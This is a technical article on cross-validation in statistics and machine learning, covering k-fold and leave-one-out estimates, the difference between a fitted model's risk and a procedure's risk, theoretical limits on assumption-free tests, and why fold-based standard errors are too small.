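# What cross-validation does and does not say about generalisation

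## How cross-validation works and what can be asked of it

Cross-validation estimates how well a statistical or machine-learning model will predict new cases, using only the data available for building it. The analyst fits a model to part of the data, measures its error on the rest, repeats this with other divisions of the data, and averages the errors into one number. Shalizi (2019), in *Evaluating Statistical Models*, calls the most common version "pretty much the industry standard". People use the number to judge a model they are about to deploy or to compare ways of building one, and some also take it as a measure of how far to trust a prediction about a single patient. These uses call for different quantities, and cross-validation suits some uses much better than others.

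### Training data, loss and overfitting

A predictive model uses an input $x$ (such as the size and location of a house) to predict an outcome $y$ (its price). An analyst produces a model by applying a *learning procedure* to a *training set* of $n$ past cases with recorded inputs and outcomes. The learning procedure covers every step, including any data cleaning and choice of settings. Many procedures use random numbers, for example to set the starting weights of a neural network, and the *seed* is the number that determines those random choices. The procedure produces a *fitted model*, which is a specific prediction rule such as the line $1.4 + 0.9x$.

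A *loss function* $\ell(\hat y, y)$ measures how wrong the prediction $\hat y$ is when the outcome is $y$. The usual choice for numerical outcomes is squared error, $(\hat y - y)^2$. A common choice for yes-or-no outcomes is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss the error rate.

The standard theory also assumes that all cases, past and future, are independent draws from one distribution $P$. Independence means that one case carries no information about the next. A single distribution means the source of cases stays the same between training and use. Different patients arriving at one hospital over one year come close to meeting both conditions. Ten measurements of the same patient are not independent, because each carries information about the others.

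A fitted model's *training error*, its average loss over the training set, usually underestimates its error on new data. The fitting procedure picked the model because it did well on the training cases, and part of that success was luck. *Cross-Validation*, a page from the manual of the Python library scikit-learn, mentions the extreme case of a model that merely repeats the outcomes in its training set, which gets a perfect score there but is useless for anything else. Shalizi shows a milder case in a simulation with 20 points scattered around a parabola. Polynomials of degree 0 to 9 fitted those points better as the degree rose, because every polynomial is a special case of the next degree up. On 20,000 new points from the same source, the quadratic did best, and the higher degrees did far worse than their training errors suggested because they had fitted the noise, which is called *overfitting*.

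### From one split to many

The simplest remedy is *hold-out* validation. One shuffles the cases, sets some aside, runs the learning procedure on the rest, and averages the fitted model's loss over the cases set aside. Because those cases were not used in the fitting, a low loss on them cannot come from having fitted their noise.

The error estimate from a single split depends on chance, and the model learns from only part of the data. James (2023), in *Resampling Methods*, predicts the fuel economy of 392 cars from their horsepower, using polynomials of degree one to ten, and randomly splits the cars in half ten times. In all ten splits, a curve with a squared term has a much lower error than a straight line, but the best degree and the estimated error vary from split to split. Each model also learns from only 196 cars, so the estimate tends to overstate the error of a model that learns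 from all 392.

*k-fold cross-validation* gives every case a turn on both sides of the split:

1. Divide the $n$ cases at random into $k$ groups of roughly equal size, the *folds*.
2. Set one fold aside and run the learning procedure on the other $k-1$.
3. Record the loss of the resulting model on each case in the fold set aside. These are *held-out losses*, because the model had no access to the cases in question.
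4. Do the same for every other fold, then average all $n$ held-out losses.

If $\kappa(i)$ denotes the fold that contains case $i$, and $\hat f^{(-\kappa(i))}$ the model fitted without that fold, the *cross-validation estimate* is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CV}}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\hat f^{(-\kappa(i))}(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

We can do cross-validation by hand with six points and three folds. In this example, the learning procedure fits a straight line by least squares, and the loss is squared error.

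| $x$ | $y$ | Fold | Line fitted to the other two folds | Prediction | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A | $1.4 + 0.9x$ | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 4 | A | $1.4 + 0.9x$ | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | B | $0.5 + 1.0x$ | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 6 | B | $0.5 + 1.0x$ | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 3 | C | $1.6 + 0.8x$ | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 7 | C | $1.6 + 0.8x$ | 6.4 | 0.36 |

The six losses sum to 4.95, so the estimate is $4.95/6 \approx 0.83$. A line fitted to all six points has a training error of 0.45.

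Analysts usually take $k$ to be 5 or 10. Setting $k=n$ gives *leave-one-out* cross-validation, in which every fold is a single case and the procedure runs $n$ times. For least-squares fits there is a shortcut that needs only the one fit to all the data. The held-out error of case $i$ equals its ordinary residual divided by $1-h_i$:

$$y_i-\hat f^{(-i)}(x_i)=\frac{y_i-\hat f(x_i)}{1-h_i}.$$

Here $h_i$ is the *leverage* of the case, which measures how strongly the case pulls the fitted line towards itself. The point at $x=6$ has a residual of 0.38 and a leverage of 0.52, which gives a held-out error of 0.80. Refitting without the point gives the same error, since the line fitted to the other five points predicts 6.2 and the outcome was 7. The leave-one-out estimate over all six points is 0.85.

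The same calculation works for a cruder procedure that ignores $x$ and always predicts the average of the training outcomes. *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions* (Stone, 1974) shows that the leave-one-out estimate for this procedure is exactly $n/(n-1)$ times the sample variance, which is $1.2 \times 3.47 = 4.16$ for these data. The line is clearly the better procedure.

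Leave-one-out can divide the data in only one way, but there are fifteen ways to divide six points into three folds of two. With so few points the choice matters a great deal, and the fifteen estimates range from 0.53 to 3.21. The highest comes from pairing neighbours (1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6), because two of the three lines then extrapolate well beyond the points they were fitted to. *Repeated cross-validation* reduces the dependence on a single division by running k-fold several times with new random divisions and averaging the results. The average over all fifteen divisions is 1.26.

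The problem shrinks in larger samples. James ran 10-fold cross-validation nine times on the 392 cars, and the nine error curves differed only slightly. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) lists several other schemes, including leave-$p$-out, which uses every possible held-out set of $p$ cases, and Monte Carlo cross-validation, which draws held-out sets at random and allows repeats. All of them average hold-out estimates and differ only in the choice of splits. Repeating cross-validation averages out the effect of how the folds fell, but it adds no new cases, so the result still depends on which six points the analyst happened to collect.

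Part of the gap between 1.26 and 0.85 arises because the lines behind the first figure were fitted to four points and those behind the second to five, and most procedures do worse with less data. Arlot and Celisse show that, for independent draws from one distribution, the size of the training sets is the only feature of the splitting scheme that affects the expected value of the estimate. Stone had already noticed that leave-one-out strictly concerns samples of size $n-1$, and he considered the slight pessimism acceptable.

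### What happens to the k models

Three-fold cross-validation on the six points produced three lines, and the analyst normally discards all three. Shalizi's code for the method returns the average errors and does not keep the coefficients from each fold. To get the model that goes into use, the analyst runs the learning procedure on the whole dataset, which here gives the line $1.13 + 0.91x$.

Fitting the final line to all the data makes sense, since more data usually gives a better model. But the 0.83 reported for that line then comes entirely from the errors of other lines. Nobody has tested the final line on a held-out case, because none are left. The fold models are evidence about the final model because they were fitted in the same way to mostly the same data. How good that evidence is depends on what one wants to know about the final model.

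### Origins and strengths

Testing a prediction rule on data not used to fit it is an older practice than the name "cross-validation". In 1931 the educational researcher Selmer Larson split a sample at random to see how far a regression equation's apparent accuracy would shrink on new cases. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey gave the first clear general account of leave-one-out in 1968, remarking that leaving out each case in turn "squeezes the data almost dry". According to Arlot and Celisse, David Allen, Mervyn Stone and Seymour Geisser independently introduced the method in the mid-1970s. Stone used it both to choose a predictor and to assess the one chosen. He preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he said had "a ring of excessive confidence about it".

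Geisser allowed for leaving out several cases at a time, and Arlot and Celisse credit him with the k-fold version. His motive was partly polemical. In Geisser (1975), *Predictivism and Sample Reuse*, he complains that statisticians concentrate on parameters that nobody can observe, whereas a client can always check a prediction by withholding some of the data. The method spread well beyond statistics. UCL Department of Statistical Science's *A little more than half a century ago* (2024) traces citations of Stone's paper from statistical journals to chemometrics and then to general science.

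Cross-validation spread for two reasons. The first is that it largely removes the optimism of training error. Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, measured this in a simulation of 100 trials. Each trial drew 14 cases from two overlapping classes, with two measurements per case, and fitted a standard linear classifier. The training error rate was on average 9.6 percentage points below the true one. Leave-one-out cross-validation estimated this shortfall at 9.1 points on average, and so corrected nearly all of it. Its estimates from single trials were much less exact, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points, against 2.8 for the bootstrap, a rival method that resamples the data with replacement. The bootstrap's average estimate was somewhat too low, at 8.0 points.

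The other merit is that the method needs no model of how the data arose. Older corrections to training error rely on one. Mallows' $C_p$, for instance, applies to least-squares regression and assumes that the noise has the same variance at every input. Cross-validation does need the cases to be independent draws from one distribution. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) points out that, beyond this, it requires only an estimator and a loss function. An analyst can therefore apply it to a procedure without knowing how that procedure works.

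### Four things a practitioner may want

Let $D$ be the training set, $S$ the seed, and $\hat f = A(D,S)$ the model that learning procedure $A$ returns. Let $(X,Y)$ be a new case from $P$, independent of $D$ and $S$. Someone about to rely on $\hat f$ might be interested in at least four quantities.

*Model risk* is the expected loss of this particular fitted model on new cases:

$$R(\hat f)=\mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(\hat f(X),Y)\big].$$

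The expectation is taken over the new case only. The training set and the seed are fixed at the ones actually used, so a different training set would give a different model risk.

*Procedure risk* averages model risk over all the training sets of size $n$ that $P$ might have supplied, and over seeds:

$$R_n(A)=\mathbb{E}_{D,S}\big[R(A(D,S))\big].$$

This number depends on the actual dataset only through its size. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) suggest in *Cross-validation* that someone deploying a specific model cares most about its model risk, while a researcher comparing algorithms may care about procedure risk.

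*Pointwise risk* is the expected loss of the fitted model at one given input $x$:

$$r(x)=\mathbb{E}_{Y}\big[\ell(\hat f(x),Y)\mid X=x\big].$$

Only the outcome varies in $r(x)$. Averaging $r(X)$ over the inputs gives the model risk but loses all information about where the model does well or badly. A doctor treating one patient wants $r(x)$ for that patient.

The fourth is a distribution rather than an expectation. The *distribution of fitted models* is the law of $A(D,S)$ when $D$ consists of $n$ fresh draws from $P$ and $S$ is a fresh seed. Whether a different sample from the same population would have led to a different decision about the same loan applicant depends on this law. Procedure risk is only the average loss of models drawn from it.

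A toy example shows how the four differ. Suppose patients come in two equally common types. Recovery takes 20 days on average for both, with a variance of 1 for type A and 9 for type B. The learning procedure averages the recovery times of ten patients and predicts that average for everyone. This time the average is 21 days. The loss is squared error.

| Quantity | New outcome | New input | Training set and seed | Value here |
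|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model risk | averaged out | averaged out | fixed | 6 |
| Procedure risk | averaged out | averaged out | averaged out | 5.5 |
| Pointwise risk | averaged out | fixed | fixed | 2 for type A, 10 for type B |
| Distribution of fitted models | not involved | not involved | free to vary | predictions with mean 20 and variance 0.5 |

The model's prediction is off by one day. This adds 1 to the variance of each type, giving 2 and 10, which average 6. Over many training sets, the prediction is right on average. The variance across all patients is 5, so the prediction has variance $5/10 = 0.5$ and the procedure risk is $5 + 0.5 = 5.5$.

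For squared error, a standard identity in course slides from Georgia Tech (2019) relates the last two rows to the second. At any input, the expected squared error over training sets is the sum of the noise variance, the squared bias of the predictions, and their variance across training sets. This gives $1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5$ for type A and $9 + 0 + 0.5 = 9.5$ for type B, which average to 5.5.

The cross-validation estimate is a single number, so at best it can estimate one of the two single-number quantities in the table, model risk and procedure risk. It cannot determine pointwise risk, which is a function of the input, because many functions have the same average. It also cannot determine the distribution of fitted models, because very different distributions over prediction rules can have the same expected loss. Which of the two risks it estimates is less obvious. Most people who run cross-validation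 have in mind the one model they are about to use, but Bates and colleagues prove that for ordinary least squares the estimate is closer, in mean squared error, to the procedure risk.

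## Whether the average describes the final model or the procedure

For least squares with given inputs, Bates and colleagues prove that the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the final model's risk. Some samples produce a better model by chance than others from the same source, and the analyst cannot tell from the estimate which kind they have.

### The independence theorem

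The theorem applies when a linear model is true. Each case has $p$ inputs, collected in a vector $x_i$, and its outcome is

$$y_i=x_i^\top\theta+\varepsilon_i.$$

Here $\theta$ is the vector of true coefficients, and the noise terms $\varepsilon_i$ are independent Gaussian draws with variance $\sigma^2$. The analyst fits the model by ordinary least squares and measures squared error.

The proof starts from the fact that adding a linear function of the inputs to every outcome shifts every least-squares line by that function, so the held-out errors do not change. In the earlier example, adding $10+2x$ to each of the six outcomes changes the line fitted without fold A from $1.4+0.9x$ to $11.4+2.9x$. At $x=1$ the line now predicts 14.3 where the outcome is 14, and the error is still 0.3. The other five errors are also unchanged, so the estimate remains 0.83.

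The analyst could just as well subtract a linear function, such as the final fitted line. That leaves only the residuals of the final fit, and cross-validation on them must again give 0.83. The estimate therefore depends on the outcomes only through the residuals.

The final model's risk depends on something else. If $\hat\theta$ denotes the fitted coefficients and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the inputs (which we take to average zero), then

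$$R(\hat f)=\sigma^2+(\hat\theta-\theta)^\top\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta).$$

This formula depends on the data only through $\hat\theta$. Least squares splits the noise into two perpendicular components. One affects the estimated coefficients and the other goes into the residuals. Perpendicular components of Gaussian noise with equal variances are independent, which completes the proof.

Bates and colleagues restate the theorem in a way that shows how odd it is. If a second team collected fresh outcomes at the same inputs and ran cross-validation on them, its estimate would be exactly as good for judging the first team's model as the first team's own estimate.

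The theorem concerns chance variation between samples from a fixed problem. If the noise variance were ten times larger, the estimate and the model's risk would both be about ten times larger, so cross-validation can still distinguish hard prediction problems from easy ones. The bootstrap, Mallows' $C_p$, and a hold-out estimate followed by a refit on all the data also have the shift property, so the same proof shows that they have the same weakness.

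### How large the difference is

A model's risk varies from sample to sample because both the noise in the outcomes and the sampled inputs vary. By the theorem, only the variation due to the inputs can be correlated with the cross-validation estimate. Bates and colleagues calculate both variances for Gaussian inputs when the number of input variables grows in proportion to the number of cases, $n$. The variance due to the noise shrinks like $1/n$ and the variance due to the inputs like $1/n^2$, so the correlation between the estimate and the model's risk tends to zero.

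The moments in their proof also give exact values. The procedure risk is $\sigma^2+\sigma^2p/(n-p-1)$. The noise contributes

$$\frac{2\sigma^4\,p\,(n-1)}{(n-p)(n-p-1)(n-p-3)}$$

to the variance of model risk. The inputs contribute that amount divided by $n-p-1$, and the correlation can be at most $1/\sqrt{n-p}$. With $\sigma^2=1$:

| Cases | Inputs | Procedure risk | Standard deviation of model risk due to noise | Standard deviation of model risk due to inputs | Largest possible correlation |
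|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 1.253 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1.250 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 1.002 | 0.0006 | 0.000006 | 0.01 |

In the first row, the risk of the model that goes into use is typically within about 0.09 of the procedure risk, so even an analyst who knew the procedure risk exactly would be off by about that much on the model's risk. The cross-validation estimate has a larger error at this sample size. In Bates and colleagues' simulation of the same case, its mean squared error was roughly 0.05, so it was typically off by 0.2 or more. The difference between the model's risk and the procedure risk accounts for only 0.008 of that mean squared error, and most of the rest is ordinary noise from averaging 100 squared errors.

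The last row shows a case with few parameters and plenty of data. Averaging 10,000 squared errors leaves a standard error of about 0.014, more than twenty times the spread in model risk. The estimate is still almost uncorrelated with how far the particular model's risk is from the average, but that difference is now so small that it doesn't matter which of the two risks the estimate describes.

The estimate is only weakly correlated with the average risk of the models that produced it, the ones fitted with a fold left out. In the simulation with 100 cases and 20 inputs, this correlation was 8.5%, against less than 1% for the final model's risk. Even so, the estimate was less accurate for the fold models' average risk than for the final model's risk, and it was closest to the procedure risk.

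### Other procedures

The proof needs both the shift property and Gaussian noise, and few procedures outside least squares have the shift property. Ridge regression, for example, is least squares with a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Adding a steep linear function to the outcomes makes the penalty shrink the coefficients by a larger amount, which changes the held-out errors. For such procedures, the only evidence comes from simulations.

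In experiments by Bates and colleagues, the correlation between the estimate and the model's risk was small for logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, but larger than for least squares. The estimate was still slightly closer to the procedure risk. For ridge regression, the correlation stayed small under a light penalty and reached 15% in some cases under a heavier one. They suggest that this is because a penalised model overfits less, so the held-out data act more like new data, but they leave a proper explanation to future work.

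*Prediction Error Estimation in Random Forests* (Krupkin and Hardin, 2023) reports a case in which the order reverses. A random forest fits several hundred decision trees, each to a random resample of the training cases, and takes the majority prediction. The simulated data had two equally common classes and either 10 or 100 inputs, of which 2 or 10 differed between the classes. For each setting, Krupkin and Hardin generated 1,000 datasets and ran four-fold cross-validation with forests of 500 trees and, where the number of cases allowed it, with logistic regression. They then measured how far each estimate was from the model risk and the procedure risk.

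The estimates lay closer to the procedure risk for logistic regression, as Bates and colleagues had found, but for forests they lay closer to the model risk at every sample size. The same was true of hold-out estimates and of *out-of-bag* estimates, which score each case using only the trees whose resamples left it out. In a small illustration with 20 datasets of 50 cases, forests with a high estimated error also tended to have a high true error, while logistic regression showed no such relationship.

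The effect was small. The two distances always differed by less than 0.01, or one percentage point of error, and the difference shrank as the samples grew. All the inputs were uncorrelated, which is rare in practice. The paper also says that the class means were drawn afresh for each repetition, which would make some repetitions easier than others. If the procedure risk averages over those draws as well, an estimate could track the model's error just because both depend on how difficult the problem is. The same would have happened with logistic regression, and it did not, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out.

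Krupkin and Hardin suggest that forests behave differently because averaging many trees reduces the variance of the predictions. This fits the ridge result, since a heavier penalty also reduces variance, but nobody has derived either effect. The estimate may therefore contain a little information about the particular model when the procedure is not least squares, but an analyst cannot currently predict how much.

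### The upward bias

For least squares, the formula for procedure risk shows how far the smaller training sets of the fold models push the estimate up. With 100 cases, 20 inputs and $\sigma^2=1$, the final model's expected risk is 1.253, and the estimates average as follows:

| Folds | Cases per training set | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.690 |
| 5 | 80 | 1.339 |
| 10 | 90 | 1.290 |
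| 100 (leave-one-out) | 99 | 1.256 |

Ten-fold cross-validation overstates the risk by 3% here, which is small compared with the estimate's typical error of 0.2. Bates and colleagues found similar or larger biases in other settings. For logistic regression with 100 cases and 20 inputs, ten-fold estimates of the error rate averaged 30.4%, while the true rate averaged 28.7%. For the lasso, a penalised regression that sets many coefficients to zero, with 50 cases and 500 inputs, the average estimate was 2.61, while the true value was 2.37.

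More data removes the bias only if the model stays the same size. With a fixed number of inputs, the bias shrinks like $1/n$, faster than the noise in the estimate. If the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of cases, the bias approaches a constant. With five cases per input, ten-fold cross-validation of least squares overestimates the error by about 0.036 however large the sample, and this eventually exceeds the noise. The bias can be worse for sparse methods such as the lasso, because they may perform very differently when trained on $0.9n$ cases rather than $n$.

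Using more folds reduces the bias, but it also raises a lower bound on the worst-case error. In *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025) prove that for any procedure that minimises training error, the worst-case mean squared error of $k$-fold cross-validation as an estimate of model risk is at least of order $\sqrt{k}/n$, whereas $n$ fresh test cases would give an error of order $1/n$.

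### What the data can establish about a procedure

Even if the estimate mainly describes the procedure, it does not support firm conclusions about the procedure without further assumptions. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, point out that researchers often confuse model risk with procedure risk. For example, a researcher may claim that logistic regression works well on some problem and support this with the hold-out error of one fitted logistic regression, which is evidence about that one model.

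Luo and Barber consider an analyst who has $N$ cases and wants to show that the procedure risk at training size $n$ is below a threshold $\tau$. The analyst may use any *black-box test*, which means running the procedure as often as desired, on subsets of the data or on invented data, with any seeds, and examining the resulting models in any way. The analyst may not reason from the procedure's code. Cross-validation followed by a comparison with $\tau$ is one such test.

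The test must also be valid without assumptions. For every procedure and every data distribution with a procedure risk of $\tau$ or more, it may wrongly declare the risk low with probability at most $\alpha$. The *power* of the test is the probability that it declares the risk low when the risk really is low. For a loss with an upper limit, Luo and Barber prove that, apart from a correction that vanishes as $N$ grows,

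$$\text{power}\;\le\;\alpha\left(1+\frac{\tau-R_n(A)}{R_{\max}-\tau}\right)^{N/n},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest risk that any model could have on this distribution.

In their worked example, a yes-or-no outcome has both answers equally common, and a rule exists that predicts it perfectly. The analyst wants to show that the procedure beats guessing, so $\tau=0.5$, and has one more case than the training size, so $N=n+1$. With $\alpha=5\%$, even a procedure that always returns a perfect model has at most about a 10% chance of passing the test.

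A thought experiment shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose procedure A always returns a perfect model. Procedure B does the same unless its training data contain a certain marked value, in which case it returns that model with every answer reversed. If half of all training sets of size $n$ contain the marked value, B's models are perfect half the time and wrong on every case the other half, so B's procedure risk is 0.5, the same as guessing.

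The analyst's own $n+1$ cases lack the marked value with probability about $1/2$. When they lack it, every run of B gives the same result as a run of A. Inventing data doesn't help, because there are infinitely many possible values and nothing in the data indicates which one is marked. So a test that approves A with probability $w$ on unmarked data approves B with probability at least about $w/2$. Validity requires $w/2\le 5\%$, so $w\le 10\%$.

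The bound loosens only when the analyst has several times as many cases as the training size in question. These are the highest possible powers for $\alpha=5\%$ and $\tau=0.5$, again leaving out the small correction:

| True error rate of the procedure | $N/n=1$ | $N/n=2$ | $N/n=3$ | $N/n=4$ | $N/n=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| 10% | 9% | 16% | 29% | 52% | 94% |
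| 30% | 7% | 10% | 14% | 19% | 27% |

In ten-fold cross-validation, each model trains on nine-tenths of the data, so $N/n$ is 10/9 and the limit for a perfect procedure is 10.8%. An analyst can always raise $N/n$ by choosing a smaller $n$, but the procedure will usually do worse with less data, and the result will apply to a training size that nobody intends to use.

A very crude test comes close to the bound. It splits the data into separate batches of $n+1$ cases, trains on $n$ cases in each batch, tests the model on the remaining case, and counts the mistakes. With a single batch, a procedure that guesses gets the one test case right half the time. To keep false approvals at 5%, the test can then approve only one in ten of the procedures that get it right, so a perfect procedure passes 10% of the time. Cross-validation makes far better use of the same data, but without assumptions it cannot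 give a noticeably better guarantee.

If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error on an unrestricted numerical outcome, the power never exceeds $\alpha$, however much data the analyst has. Luo and Barber also prove a similar bound for deciding which of two procedures is better.

Testing a single fitted model is easier. Someone who guesses gets all five of five held-out cases right about 3% of the time, so five cases are enough to show, at the 5% level, that a perfect model beats guessing.

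A procedure with a hidden trigger is unrealistic, but milder versions exist. One mistyped value can ruin a least-squares fit, and the risk can't be seen in a sample without such a value. The bound also applies only to guarantees that hold for every procedure and every distribution. An analyst who knows that the procedure is, say, nearest-neighbour prediction can do much better.

For the same reason, the results for least squares do not conflict with this. Bates and colleagues assume a linear model with Gaussian noise and ask which risk the estimate is closer to on average. An estimate can be close to the procedure risk in that setting with no guarantee outside it.

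### Why stability seldom helps

The obvious assumption to add is stability, which rules out procedures whose results change a lot when a few training cases change. Luo and Barber measure it by the average change $\beta$ in the loss on a new case when the analyst deletes one of the $n$ training cases. For a procedure without random seeds they show that

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|R(\hat f)-R_n(A)\big|\;\le\;2n\beta.$$

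If $\beta$ shrinks faster than $1/n$, the right-hand side goes to zero, and model risk and procedure risk become nearly equal. The analyst can then measure one fitted model on held-out cases and report the result for the procedure too.

A weaker stability assumption that allows $\beta$ to be as large as $2B/n$, where $B$ is the upper limit of the loss, gives the same bound on power as no stability assumption. It does not help because it still allows Procedure B, whose models each have a risk of either 0 or 1 although their average risk is 0.5. Procedure B meets the assumption because deleting a training case changes its model only if that case is the only marked one in the training set, which has a probability of about $0.35/n$.

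Stability makes it possible to estimate the procedure's risk only when that risk is close to the final model's risk. Least squares with Gaussian noise meets this condition. If the linear model holds, the spread of model risk around procedure risk falls from 0.09 with 100 cases to 0.03 with 1,000. For a complicated procedure, the analyst would have to establish stability by theory, because black-box tests of stability have limits of their own, according to an earlier result by Kim and Barber that Luo and Barber cite.

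### Assessing one particular model

An analyst who cares about one model can use the one fitted to the training part of a hold-out split. Its average loss on the held-out part is an unbiased estimate of its risk, and the usual standard error is valid. The independence theorem does not apply here, because it concerns a model fitted to all the data.

Many analysts instead measure the error on held-out cases, then refit on all the data and report the earlier error for the new model. In the abstract of the published version of their paper, Bates and colleagues advise against this for anyone who reports a confidence interval, because refitting invalidates the interval. The standard error reflects only the noise in the held-out losses, not the chance difference in error between the two models or the improvement from the additional data.

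The reported standard error is usually only slightly too small. With 100 cases, 20 inputs, a fifth of the data held out and $\sigma^2=1$, it is typically about 0.43, while the typical distance between the estimate and the refitted model's risk is about 0.46. Bates and colleagues write that this shortfall is not a major concern in practice.

Without refitting, the model in use has learned from fewer cases, which raises its expected risk from 1.253 to 1.339 in this example. With 10,000 cases and the same 20 inputs, holding out a fifth raises the expected risk by only 0.0005, so there is little reason to refit. With 100 cases, most people would rather refit. They can still use nested cross-validation to put an interval around the refitted model's risk, although it has to be wider than an interval for the procedure risk.

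Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, keep the hold-out model and try to improve the estimate of its risk by combining two sources. The first is the error on one small hold-out set, which is noisy. The second is Monte Carlo cross-validation with many random splits of the same size, which is much steadier but describes models trained on other splits.

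It borrows a *random-effects model* from the statistics of combining medical studies. The true risks of the models from the different splits are treated as draws from one Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$ (unrelated to the threshold $\tau$ above). Each hold-out error is its model's true risk plus sampling noise. The variance $\tau^2$ is estimated from how much more the hold-out errors differ between splits than sampling noise would explain, with an allowance for splits that share held-out cases. The simpler of two versions then estimates the chosen model's risk as

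$$\frac{\hat R_0/\hat\sigma_0^2+\hat\mu/\hat\tau^2}{1/\hat\sigma_0^2+1/\hat\tau^2},$$

where $\hat R_0$ is its own hold-out error, $\hat\sigma_0$ the standard error of that number, and $\hat\mu$ the average over all the splits.

Suppose the model's own hold-out error is 20 with a standard error of 3, the average over the splits is 16, and the models' true risks have a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives the hold-out error a weight of one-fifth, so the estimate is 16.8. If the models' true risks varied more, or the hold-out set were larger, the estimate would move towards 20. A second version puts prior distributions on $\mu$ and $\tau^2$ and computes the estimate by simulation, which also gives an interval.

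Pan and colleagues tested the method on records of hourly bicycle rentals. They drew 300 records to work with and used the other 17,079 to find out each model's true risk almost exactly. The models were random forests, each estimate used 40 additional splits, and the whole exercise ran 299 times. With 80 records for training and 220 held out, the results were:

| Estimate of the chosen model's risk | Average absolute error |
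|---|---|
| Its own hold-out error | 2,050 |
| Average over all splits | 2,040 |
| Random-effects estimate with priors | 1,925 |
| Random-effects estimate, simple formula | 1,940 |

The true risk was 17,665 on average, so all four estimates were off by about 11%, and the new method reduced the error by roughly one-twentieth. This was one of the settings where it beat both older estimates. With a large training set and a small hold-out set, the average over the splits was far better than the model's own hold-out error, and the new estimates only matched it. The model's own hold-out error tended to be better when the training set was small and the hold-out set was large, and the new estimates did about as well. The main benefit of the new estimates is that the analyst doesn't need to know in advance which older estimate to trust.

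The plain average does well despite the independence theorem because, when the models from different splits are nearly equally good, a precise estimate of the typical model's performance is a better guide to any one of them than a noisy estimate of that model's own performance. An estimate can thus be useful for a particular model without containing any information about how that model differs from the others.

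The method rests on assumptions that are only roughly true. It treats the models' true risks as independent draws, although the models were trained on overlapping parts of the same 300 records, and the estimated sampling variances as exact. Its 95% intervals contained the true risk 93% to 96% of the time in the bicycle data, but only 89% to 95% of the time in a lasso simulation with 150 cases, and 85% to 93% when the outcome was yes or no. Pan and colleagues suggest using the bootstrap to correct the shortfall. Their estimate, like the plain hold-out estimate, measures the model's average performance, not its pointwise risk, and applies only to the model fitted to the training part of the data.

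## Why the folds understate the uncertainty of the average

An analyst who reports a cross-validation estimate usually wants an error bar to go with it. The obvious choice uses the spread of the held-out losses. If the losses are $e_1,\dots,e_n$ and their average is $\bar e$, the usual standard error of an average is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\bar e)^2},$$

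and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side. For the six points and three folds of the earlier example, the standard error is 0.33 and the interval is $0.83\pm0.54$. This *naive interval* treats the losses as independent. They are not, because every case tests one model and helps to train the others, and the interval usually comes out too narrow.

### How one case affects the other losses

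Suppose the outcome at $x=6$ had been 9 instead of 7. If the losses were independent, only the loss at $x=6$ would change. In fact five of the six change:

| $x$ | Fold | Held-out loss if the outcome at $x=6$ is 7 | Held-out loss if it is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 4 | A | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 2 | B | 2.25 | 2.49 |
| 5 | B | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | C | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | C | 0.36 | 6.76 |

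The unusual outcome at $x=6$ is hard to predict, so its loss is high. It also tilts the lines that predict folds A and B, which here makes all four of those predictions worse. It doesn't change the loss at $x=3$, because the two points are in the same fold and the line that predicts them was fitted without either. But their losses are still connected, since a poor line would raise both.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2003), in *No unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, show that three numbers describe all of this dependence. They assume that the cases are independent draws from one distribution and that the learning procedure ignores the order of its training cases. Then no case is special and no fold is special, so the $n\times n$ covariance matrix of the losses contains only three different values:

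- $v$, the variance of a single held-out loss;
- $c_{\text{same}}$, the covariance of two losses in the same fold;
- $c_{\text{diff}}$, the covariance of two losses in different folds.

With $m=n/k$ cases per fold, the matrix has $n$ entries equal to $v$, $n(m-1)$ equal to $c_{\text{same}}$ and $n(n-m)$ equal to $c_{\text{diff}}$. The variance of an average is the sum of all the entries divided by $n^2$, so

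$$\operatorname{Var}(\widehat{\mathrm{CV}}_k)=\frac{1}{n}\,v+\frac{m-1}{n}\,c_{\text{same}}+\frac{n-m}{n}\,c_{\text{diff}}.$$

The covariance within a fold, $c_{\text{same}}$, is the variance of model risk for models trained on $n-m$ cases, so it cannot be negative. This is because, once the model is fixed, the two losses are independent and both have that model's risk as their mean. The covariance between folds arises partly because the two training sets overlap and partly because each case helps to train the model that predicts the other. It can be negative, although Bates and colleagues expect it to be positive in most problems.

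The naive standard error accounts for little more than the first term, but even tiny covariances can matter because their weights are far larger. With 100 cases and ten folds, the weights on $v$, $c_{\text{same}}$ and $c_{\text{diff}}$ are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90. If losses in different folds have a correlation of just 0.01, the last term is nearly as large as the first, and the true variance is almost double what the analyst reports.

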